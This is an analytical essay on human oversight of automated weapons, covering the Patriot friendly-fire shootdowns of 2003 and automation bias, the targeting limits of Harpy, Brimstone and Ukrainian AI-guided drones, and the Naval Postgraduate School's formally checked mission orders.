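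The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work, gives less than ten seconds. The board and Hawley may have counted from different moments. The crew could have called up some flight data and questioned a neighbouring battery in a minute, but probably not in ten seconds. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

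*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. This finding means that the rules permitted the shot.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify targets, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

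In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, described avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April he was flying back to his carrier from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its command centre. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what appeared to be a missile, aimed at the battery itself. Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking one real missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

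In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant to prepare for a shot, but either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Central Command's summary instead describes an order to launch two missiles. If Hawley is right, the officer who was supposed to provide the second look gave permission to fire without realising it.

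The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes there was no object there. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. The question is hard to settle because, as Riggs reports, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

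On either account, the second battery added little evidence, because two radars of the same type, running the same software in the same electronic clutter, can easily make the same mistake.

There had been warnings. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army didn't tell the units in Kuwait. Riggs's team was in a Patriot operations centre when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

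### 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the Army was fighting.

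In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose that the system raises an alarm for a fraction $d$ of the $N_m$ missiles and for a fraction $f$ of the $N_f$ friendly sorties. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{missile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d N_m}{d N_m + f N_f}.$$

The board's summary gives no false-alarm rate, so the rates below are assumptions. The table also assumes that the system detects every missile.

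| Assumed false-alarm rate per friendly sortie | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |

In the middle row, the system classifies 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly, yet four out of five alarms are false. A crew taught in training that the computer was 99.9% accurate might reasonably but wrongly assume that an alarm almost certainly meant a missile.

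An unanswered IFF interrogation is weak evidence that a target is hostile, for the same reason. If 2% of friendly sorties had faulty IFF (also an assumed figure), 820 friendly flights would have failed to answer, compared with the nine missiles.

The number of flights also understates the opportunities for error, because several of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre might watch the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board therefore put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still produce two false alarms.

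A second check can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the middle row, a speed check that rejected 90% of the false alarms and passed every real missile would leave about four false alarms and nine real alarms, raising the share of real alarms from 18% to 69%. The share would stay at 18% if the second check were a radar that repeated the first one's mistakes.

The calculation averages over a month, but the odds change from hour to hour. If an enemy fired 100 missiles while 50 friendly aircraft were flying, the one-in-1,000 rate would produce 0.05 false alarms, and crews would be right to trust nearly every alarm. But they would need to know whether they were facing many missiles or mostly friendly aircraft, and a crew with poor communications might not.

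### Automation bias and the work of monitoring

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People stop monitoring the machine properly and accept its recommendations without weighing them. Hawley attributes most of the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, rather than to lazy operators.

Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach the training courses. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether they could. Patriot units taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. An Army inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment.

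Part of this trust came from the 1991 Gulf War. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) recalls that the Army first claimed Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. GAO later estimated that Patriots destroyed 9% of the Scuds they tried to engage. Hawley thinks that self-congratulation after 1991 made the Army complacent about automatic mode, and says he warned colleagues about it in 1992. After the shootdowns, he published an updated warning in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

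Monitoring a weapon is hard because there is less to do than when controlling it by hand. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When the alarm sounds, a supervisor has to work out where the friendly aircraft are and what the target has been doing, which an operator working each engagement by hand would already know. People are also poor at staying alert for hours when nothing happens, and Hawley and colleagues add that supervisors lose skills they rarely use.

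A more reliable machine can make this worse. Suppose the watch officer at the anchorage has seen 500 alerts about attack boats, all of them correct. She has had no practice at spotting a false alert and has good reason to approve the next one. If the 501st alert mistakes a harbour pilot's launch for an attack boat, she may notice too late.

### The missiles that Patriot stopped and the one it missed

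Patriot succeeded at its main task in 2003, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful engagements and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Hawley counted 11 engagements by US crews, including two against friendly aircraft. By the measures used for the anchorage craft, recall was 100% for the missiles that threatened defended areas, and precision was 82%.

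Sceptics thought the Iraqi missiles were easy targets. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that they were slower than Scuds and that Patriot had failed to stop low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the missiles were slower than Scuds, but argued that their short range and the need to intercept them high up, in case they carried chemicals, made the job harder.

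Failing to intercept a missile can kill far more people than a mistaken launch. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, and the Patriot battery protecting the area never fired. GAO traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth has no exact binary form, so a 24-bit register truncated it. The resulting error grew while the computer ran. After 100 hours it was 0.34 seconds, enough to shift the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 metres.

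Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing the drift after only eight hours. The Israelis had found the problem using data recorders, which American commanders had decided not to use because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Army warned crews about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack.

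A crew thinking of Dhahran could defend firing even when most alarms are false. In the middle row of the table, an alarm has an 18% chance of being real. If a missile would kill 28 people and a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, holding fire results in about 5.0 expected deaths and firing in about 1.6. But most missiles don't hit a full barracks. If the average missile would kill five people, holding fire results in 0.9 expected deaths and is the better choice. Crews under attack can't do this calculation, and in either case a quick check that removes most false alarms would save more lives than always firing or always waiting.

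Commanders overcorrected after White's death. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers authorised the shot. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get authorisation, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

The longer-term changes were more useful. The Royal Air Force's commander recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of IFF failure. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006 that was meant to fix many of these problems, Hawley saw similar mistakes, including simulated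 attacks on friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that training was still too short and that crews still changed jobs before becoming proficient.

Other forces still shoot down friendly aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December. Automation may not have caused either incident, but both show how hard it still is to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

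### What a supervisor needs

On the night White died, a Patriot crew about 100 miles further south nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in his pair. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, that jet's symbol on the screen had also changed to a ballistic missile, and the crew had orders to launch. The officers had more time because they were further from the front. They held fire while they examined the flight data, and the pilot survived.

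The two crews had the same type of weapon and the same kind of false alarm, so the time each crew had probably explains much of the difference in outcome. A supervisor without enough time has no real control, like the watch officer at the anchorage whose stop command came too late.

The extra time helped because the officers had something to check. A supervisor should have information that doesn't fail whenever the classifier fails. Speed data or a list of returning flights would have been more useful than a second Patriot screen. For the anchorage craft, a harbour schedule or a separate camera feed would be better than a confidence score from the software that raised the alarm.

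Training has to include unannounced false alarms in realistic proportions. If all 50 alarms in an exercise are real, crews learn to fire quickly. If 40 are false, they learn to check but may then hesitate in a real raid, so they need both kinds of exercise. Testers can count how many false alarms a crew rejects and how many real missiles it lets through. Such training is harder to design for crews supervising learned agents, whose errors are harder to anticipate.

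Finally, the supervisor needs authority to refuse, and commanders have to expect her to use it. A unit that trains people to engage early might have punished the southern crew for delaying an order to launch. Formal authority alone isn't enough. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, the officer on watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

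Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy group's paper on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This is true of Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode, but less true of the missing radio equipment and IFF codes and the training, which the Army could have corrected without redesigning anything. An assurance case for a supervised weapon therefore has to cover the battery as deployed, including its crew and communications.

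Some attacks will always be too fast for a person to check each alarm. Commanders then have to exercise human control in advance, by deciding where and when automatic mode may be on, which kinds of track it may engage and which routes friendly aircraft will fly home.

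## Harpy, Brimstone and Ukraine's drones: attacks limited by area, time and target

Commanders can exercise this kind of advance control by limiting what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. Israel's Harpy attacks only things that transmit like an enemy radar. In its radar-guided mode, Britain's Brimstone missile attacks only inside an area its users set before launch. Most of Ukraine's AI-equipped drones pursue only a target that a pilot has already marked.

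### Harpy: one kind of signal

Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target with a built-in warhead. It finds air defence radars by detecting their transmissions. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) and says crews can launch it without knowing where the radars are. It can stay on a mission for up to nine hours, according to Palladyne AI's sales page, also titled *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*.

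Before launching Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, operators choose which kinds of signal it should look for and where it should search. After launch, the weapon determines whether a transmission matches, which radar to attack and when to dive. According to Just Security, Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition because its operators choose a class of target rather than particular radars.

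The signal is a good limit because few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. But Harpy's seeker can't detect what is next to the radar. A commander might check the map for hospitals and launch at noon. If a radar crew parks its truck beside a hospital at three o'clock and starts transmitting, Harpy will identify the radar correctly and dive. Even if the enemy is illegally using the patients as a shield, the attacker must still weigh the harm to them, and nobody is able to do that here. At 30 km/h the truck could have come from 90 km away, so the commander could learn little at noon about what would be near the radar at three.

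An enemy can also set up a decoy, a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. Attacking a decoy in an empty field would waste one munition, but attacking one on the roof of an apartment block could kill many people. The crew of a real radar can instead switch it off. Harpy then has nothing to attack, but a silent radar can't guide missiles at aircraft either, so the mission may succeed without an explosion. Counting destroyed radars would miss these successes, so Harpy's effectiveness is hard to measure. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochure but gives no figures.

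CNAS (2014) found it curious that Harpy was still the only weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports that a later, smaller version adds a camera and, according to IAI, lets operators stop an attack at any stage. With a camera and a working radio link, an operator might notice a hospital near the target. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* does not class many newer loitering munitions as clearly autonomous, because humans control the release of force, but it still finds a trend toward more autonomy in targeting.

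### Brimstone: a search area on the map

The Royal Air Force wanted Brimstone for a war against massed Soviet armour, in which a jet might have one pass over a column of tanks and no time to guide a missile to each. The missile therefore carries its own radar. In Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force’s New Precision Strike Weapon*, a squadron's weapons leader lists what people set before launch:

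- the target's expected position
- the distance at which the missile starts searching
- the distance at which it stops searching
- the distance at which it destroys itself
- the attack mode, such as a single point, a column or an area

Brimstone ignores everything before the line where its search begins, since friendly troops might be there. Past that line, its radar scans the ground and its software checks whether any echo looks like an armoured vehicle. In column mode, each missile in a salvo targets a vehicle at a different place in the column, so that they don't all hit the first tank. If a missile finds no suitable target, it destroys itself. The Washington think tank CSIS calls the search area a "kill box".

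These limits are much tighter in area and time than Harpy's. A supersonic missile crosses a box 4 km long in about 12 seconds, so little can change during the search. The limit on target type is weaker, because a truck can produce an echo like an armoured vehicle's, and a metal frame under a tarpaulin might too.

The same limit can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Suppose there are $\rho$ civilian objects per square kilometre in a search area $A$, another $r$ arrive every hour, and the weapon searches for $T$ hours. If it mistakes each one for a target with probability $q$, the expected number of mistaken matches is

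$$M = q(\rho A + rT).$$

A commander can reduce $A$ and $T$, and engineers can reduce $q$, but $\rho$ and $r$ depend on where the war is. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Search | Civilian objects it meets | Chance of mistaking each one | Expected mistaken matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-hunting missile, 4 km² on an evacuated front, 12 seconds | 0.2 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Same missile, 4 km² at the edge of a town, 12 seconds | 40 | 5% | 2 |
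| Vehicle-hunting drone, same 4 km², nine hours, 20 arrivals an hour | 220 | 5% | 11 |
| Radar-hunting drone, 1,000 km² with ten civilian transmitters, nine hours | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The radar hunter makes no more mistakes than the missile on the evacuated front, although it searches 250 times the area for nine hours. A drone that hunted vehicles for that long would be dangerous. This difference may partly answer CNAS's question, since few military targets have a signature as distinctive as a radar's. The calculation leaves out civilians near a correctly identified target, so it does not cover the hospital case.

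### Why Britain wanted an operator for Afghanistan

In Afghanistan the Royal Air Force faced insurgents in pickup trucks. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup full of insurgents. British rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, which made the original Brimstone unusable there.

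A tank is a military object whoever is driving it, but a pickup is a target only because of who is inside and what they are doing. Even a better radar could not have shown this, so someone had to watch the truck, perhaps for some time, and decide whether it was a target.

Britain therefore added a laser seeker as an urgent requirement. A person points a laser at the chosen vehicle and the missile homes in on the reflection. At the speed of sound, the missile would take about 35 seconds to cover its original range of 12 km, so if civilians approach the vehicle early in the flight, the person may have time to move the laser spot away. The modified missile entered service in 2008. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017), still advertised an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

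Laser guidance gives the operator control, but someone must keep the laser on each target until impact and needs a clear view of it. The radar works through smoke and fog, and one crew can use it to fire a whole salvo. Britain kept the older radar-only mode, and MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) lists it alongside a laser-only mode and one that combines both seekers.

The Royal Air Force first used the radar-guided salvo in combat in Libya in 2011, after NATO located a large concentration of government armoured vehicles near Sebha. This was much closer to the kind of war Brimstone was designed for. Crews fired about two dozen missiles and saw seven or eight vehicles burning, though Defense Media Network considers further hits very likely. It also reports a 98% success rate for more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya, but does not define success or separate the two kinds of guidance.

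The best published trial figures for Brimstone are from 2005, when the Royal Air Force fired 22 missiles and hit with 21, including shots at moving targets. A missile with a true hit rate of 80% would score at least 21 hits in about one in 20 series of 22 shots. The hit rate also doesn't measure how often a missile destroys itself, as programmed, when its search area contains only civilian vehicles such as buses, which is the more important safety question.

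### Ukraine: a target chosen before the link fails

Jamming in Ukraine has made drones more dependent on terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack. A pilot flies the drone by radio until its camera shows the target, then marks the target on a screen and hands control to the software. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the software keeps steering the drone toward the target.

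The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where surveillance had found signs of a Russian drone team. After jammers stopped two ordinary drones, a pilot called Lipa sent a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Lipa's navigator checked the building against a map, and Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its link during the dive and hit an outside wall. It was unclear whether it hurt anyone.

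The pilot selects a particular object, and the drone mostly decides how to reach it. This restricts the target more tightly than Harpy or Brimstone does, but it depends on the pilot choosing correctly from a video feed. Software may also influence the choice. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that summarised the investigation, the Bumblebee's maker claims that the drone highlights soldiers and vehicles before pilots notice them. A pilot who trusts the highlighting is in much the same position as the watch officer at the anchorage with her box labelled "attack boat, 97%". A convincing decoy could fool both the pilot and the software.

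A correct choice of target can also become wrong before the drone strikes. Underdog, an add-on module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could initially take over from the pilot 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 it could do so at 2,000 metres. The longer range helps pilots stay clear of jammers around the target, but at 100 km/h it also lengthens the unsupervised part of an attack from 14 seconds to 72 if the link fails as soon as the module takes over. In 72 seconds, someone could walk 100 metres to the target.

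The software might also lose the target. In a demonstration that The New York Times watched, an Underdog drone repeatedly chased down a black SUV whose driver tried to evade it. The SUV was alone on farm tracks in daylight. On a busy road, the SUV might pass behind a truck, and the software could then follow the wrong vehicle.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, combined several limits. Ukrainians smuggled the drones close to the bases in trucks. Just Security says operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their paths and prioritise targets by camera after losing the signal. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes drones that continued along a programmed route and struck designated targets. Large aircraft parked on a military airfield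 are about the most favourable targets for such drones, because they stand still, look distinctive and have few civilians nearby.

Other systems have looser limits on their targets. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has trained drones to search for a type of stationary object, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. DroneXL reports that the company has also developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without human approval. Pilots can abort attacks that the software has chosen, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. It is unclear whether anyone has used them this way. Bode and Watts (2023), writing for the ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, trace a shift from early munitions that targeted radars to later ones aimed at people, including in populated areas. Civilians may be much harder to distinguish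 from soldiers than civilian objects are from radars.

### V2U and Kargu-2

The evidence that two often-cited weapons already choose their own targets in combat is weaker than accounts of them suggest.

Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security says it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. But ten months later, The New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. Ukrainian intelligence may know the weapon well, but it also has reasons to emphasise the threat because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

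In 2021 a United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating forces in Libya, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The missing connection doesn't prove full autonomy, since Lipa's Bumblebee also finished its attack without one, after a human had chosen the building. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* leaves open whether the Libyan attack was the first of its kind.

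Bode and Watts use the Kargu-2 to show how much public knowledge of these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. A company may advertise autonomy to customers and deny it to critics. Watts and Bode add in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that a weapon may have autonomous features no one has used in the field. Examining a captured drone could show what its software can do, but probably not what its crew allowed it to do on a particular day.

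### How well terminal guidance works

The most quoted comparison comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews. Other figures come from DroneXL's summary and from Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site that reported a trial of the Bulava, a longer-range attack drone.

| Weapon | Reported success | Basis of the figure | Jamming reported with it |
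|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with autonomous navigation (CSIS) | 70–80%, against 10–20% without it | Interviews with officials and manufacturers | No level given |
| Bumblebee (DroneXL) | Over 70% direct hits | Manufacturer's sales pamphlet | No level given |
| Merops, which intercepts other drones (DroneXL) | As high as 95% | Ukraine's first deputy prime minister | No level given |
| Bulava (Euromaidan Press) | 5 of 5 | Trial launches in Donetsk | "Intense" |

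CSIS provides the only comparison of drones with and without the technology. The comparison is consistent with another finding from the same study, that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone succeeds with probability $p$, a crew needs $1/p$ drones per target on average, which is about 8 at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. But both findings come from one study, and some of the people interviewed for it make the equipment. CSIS also warns that precision is not very high, and that forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". The Bulava result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A drone with a hit rate of only 55% would still hit five out of five about one time in 20.

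Several technicians who use these weapons told The New York Times that AI-enhanced drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This could be consistent with CSIS's figures if skilled pilots are more accurate only when their link isn't jammed. For example, if a skilled pilot hits 60% of the time with a clear link and 10% under jamming, while the software hits 50% of the time in either case, the software does better overall once jamming affects more than a fifth of attacks. A pilot who can choose between manual control and the software on each flight would do better than either alone.

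A fair test would use the same crews, drones and jammers, and decide at random whether each flight could use the software. Counts of strikes can't replace this test because they leave out misses. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, DroneXL reports. The videos that units post online have the same problem. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a repost of a France 24 investigation, found that nine of 13 strike videos showed attacks more than 80 km behind the front, which is good evidence of the drone's range but almost no evidence of its reliability.

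Crews seem to find AI guidance useful. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described AI guidance as widespread on short-range drones and newly common on those that attack supply convoys far behind the front. Still, humans usually stay involved until the last stretch of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, says full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

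These figures all measure effectiveness, and none of them measures unintended engagements. A drone that hits its target 75% of the time might crash harmlessly in a field the other 25%, or it might hit the wrong car.

### Are narrow limits enough?

Supporters of narrow limits argue that a machine working within them only carries out a human decision. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), the philosopher Erich Riesen points out that such weapons follow rules they cannot disobey. T.X. Hammes of the US National Defense University adds that a human must always design the weapon and set its parameters. Some governments want to write such limits into international law.

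The argument works well for area and time, which simple software can enforce automatically, but less well for target type. Engineers can give a missile a test for tank-like echoes but not the rule "attack only tanks", so a missile that hits a bus may have followed its test correctly. Landmines also work as their designers intended, in a fixed place, but Brookings notes that a treaty bans mines that trigger when they detect a person, partly because they can't tell civilians from combatants.

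In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), Browne, Harp and colleagues, who are US Air Force officers, make a broader case against relying on autonomy in combat. They criticize the Air Force's plan for autonomous combat aircraft and identify three unsolved problems.

The first is perception. Combat pilots have to build a picture of what is happening from sensors that contradict one another, and can recognise when they don't understand it. Browne and colleagues argue that machines can't yet do this. The second is data. AI systems do badly in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and no air force can collect complete data on a war before it starts. Browne and colleagues cite a cancer-detection program whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when it was used at another hospital. The third is deception. In one experiment, tiny alterations to radar images made target-recognition software misclassify military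 vehicles up to 64% of the time. US Marines got past an experimental surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box or pretending to be trees. Software under such attacks often reports high confidence in its wrong answers, so raising the confidence threshold may not help.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully, but it was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars. Large AI models have also improved a great deal since 2025, but a small drone can't carry one. CSIS found Ukrainian companies training small models to run on cheap chips. The companies must keep updating these models as the enemy changes its camouflage.

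Narrow limits on area, time and target avoid much of the perception problem. Harpy can home in on a radar without interpreting the air battle around it, and Lipa's drone needed no concept of a warehouse. A person has to understand the situation instead, and that understanding becomes outdated after launch. It may remain accurate for the 12 seconds of a Brimstone search, but not for nine hours over roads where radar trucks can move.

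The war has partly solved the data problem for Ukraine, because companies can retrain their software on footage from the front. A country at peace can't do this, and would fight its first battles with software that had never been trained on footage of the enemy's latest equipment. Retraining on combat footage also means that developers discover some errors only after those errors have hurt someone.

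Deception is the hardest of the three to address with narrow limits. A small search area limits how much damage a fooled weapon can do, but an enemy who works out the limits can put decoys inside them. CSIS reports that AI software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. That may well be true of decoys like those in its training data, but the claim is less reassuring about new decoys designed to defeat that particular software.

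Browne and colleagues want autonomous aircraft to stay in development until they have handled all three problems well in realistic conditions. The same standard would suit weapons with narrower limits, and the tests for a missile like Brimstone could be simple. Testers could fill the search area with buses, pickups and an opposing team's best decoys, but no tanks, and count how many missiles destroy themselves without attacking anything.

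## Machine-checkable mission orders at the Naval Postgraduate School

A missile can stay within every limit its crew has set and still do harm if the crew forgot one. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, have been developing a way to catch such errors before launch. In their Ethical Control project, a person writes a mission as a series of goals, with constraints and a next step for each possible outcome. Software then checks the order for gaps and contradictions. According to the project's web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the purpose is to make commanders confident that a machine will follow its instructions and respect its prohibitions.

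The idea grew out of work on two small uncrewed submarines. Phoenix, which the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s, stood in for a submarine commander by reasoning from rules to decide what to do. It worked, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they wrote out the mission's steps and branches in advance, so they could check every possible outcome to confirm that the mission did what they intended. Brutzman, Blais and Wu recount this work in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020), which the weapons manufacturer Raytheon funded.

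The project takes a similar view of machine learning. In the conference talk *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Don Brutzman (2020) accepts that learned software can help classify contacts from noisy sensor data, but considers it unsuitable for following rules of engagement. The order itself should stay simple enough for an officer to read.

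### Three outcomes for every goal

Each goal ends in success, failure or exception. If the anchorage craft searches an area for attack boats, finding one is a success and finding none is a failure. An exception means that the craft can't or shouldn't carry on normally. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) includes cases where continuing would be unethical, time has run out, or the machine can't tell whether it has succeeded. Aries had only success and failure. The third outcome is useful because a craft that finds nothing should probably search somewhere else, while a craft that is about to break a rule should stop.

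In symbols, let $G$ be the set of goals and $T$ the final ones, at which the mission ends. The order is then a starting goal and a function

$$\delta : (G \setminus T) \times \{\text{success}, \text{failure}, \text{exception}\} \to G,$$

which gives the next goal for each outcome of each goal that isn't final. If $\delta$ has no value for some goal and outcome, the order has a gap.

The project's Mission Execution Ontology is a formal vocabulary for writing such orders. It defines terms such as "mission", "goal", "constraint" and "vehicle", and the relations allowed between them. For example, a mission starts with exactly one goal, a constraint on a mission applies to all its goals, and no goal can be its own next step. Planners write a mission in a structured command language and convert it into this vocabulary, and general-purpose logic software can then process it.

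A reasoner is software that looks for contradictions. *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions* (Blais and Brutzman, 2020) describes an early test in which a reasoner found two goals in a mission against pirates that led straight back to themselves. Nothing else had revealed the errors, which the team then corrected. But the slides also include a note to find out why a second, offline check was missing some problems.

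A reasoner of this kind may not report a missing branch, because it treats missing information as unknown rather than as an error. The project therefore also runs queries that list every goal with its three next steps, so a missing branch would appear as an empty cell.

The checker can't establish that a vehicle is able to carry out its mission. Two of the project's rules would allow a vehicle to take on a mission only if it could accomplish every goal and identify every constraint. Brutzman marks both as impossible to express in the logic used. A separate query could probably test whether a vehicle meets them, but it would depend on what engineers had recorded about the vehicle. The Naval Postgraduate School specifies in the ontology that a vehicle's ability to meet a goal indicates "achievability, not actual achievement". If an engineer has recorded that the anchorage craft can recognise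 crewed vessels, the checker will accept this whether or not there is fog.

The checker also doesn't guarantee that a mission will end. The ontology's notes call for missions without loops, but the reasoners could not handle the full rule, so the ontology enforces only a weaker rule that a goal can't directly follow itself. The researchers also found that realistic missions need loops, since a craft on patrol has to keep looking. Brutzman and colleagues recommend writing the conditions for leaving each loop, such as a deadline or low power, into the order as constraints, but this was still future work in 2020.

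### The pirate mission

In one of the project's four published missions, an armed uncrewed craft protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The Naval Postgraduate School has posted the full table of goals. In outline, the mission runs as follows:

1. The craft launches and travels to the merchant ship's estimated position.
2. It searches for the ship. If it fails, it asks for guidance and tries again.
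3. It follows the ship from beyond the range of small arms and reports regularly, until the situation or its orders change.
4. It photographs nearby boats and classifies them as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A human commander must approve the classifications. Without approval, the craft goes back to following the ship.
5. It warns the pirates by loudspeaker, light, siren, smoke and radio, and keeps the merchant crew informed.
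6. It watches the response. If the pirates retreat, it goes back to following the ship, and if they attack, it counterattacks. Otherwise it keeps watching. If its orders change, it may fire a warning shot, after which it classifies the boats again.
7. In a counterattack, it engages the pirate boats in order of priority, shooting to disable or kill. If the pirates retreat, it returns to step 3, and if not, usually to step 6.

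Almost every exception sends the craft to a recovery point. Three of the table's 49 goals are final. The other 46 have three branches each, and all 138 branches have a destination, so a search for empty cells would find no gaps.

But following the branches by hand turns up several problems. No branch leads to the goal for low fuel, so a craft running out of fuel would never reach the instructions for staying near the merchant ship. Nor does any branch lead to the goal at which people monitoring an attack can interrupt it. Software outside the table might be able to jump to these goals, but the order doesn't provide for it. A short program could find unreachable goals by starting at launch and marking every goal it can reach, which would leave 4 of the 49 unmarked.

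Another goal is for the craft to confirm its authority for the mission. The craft moves to the next step whether it succeeds or fails, so a craft that could not confirm its authority would carry on towards a possible attack.

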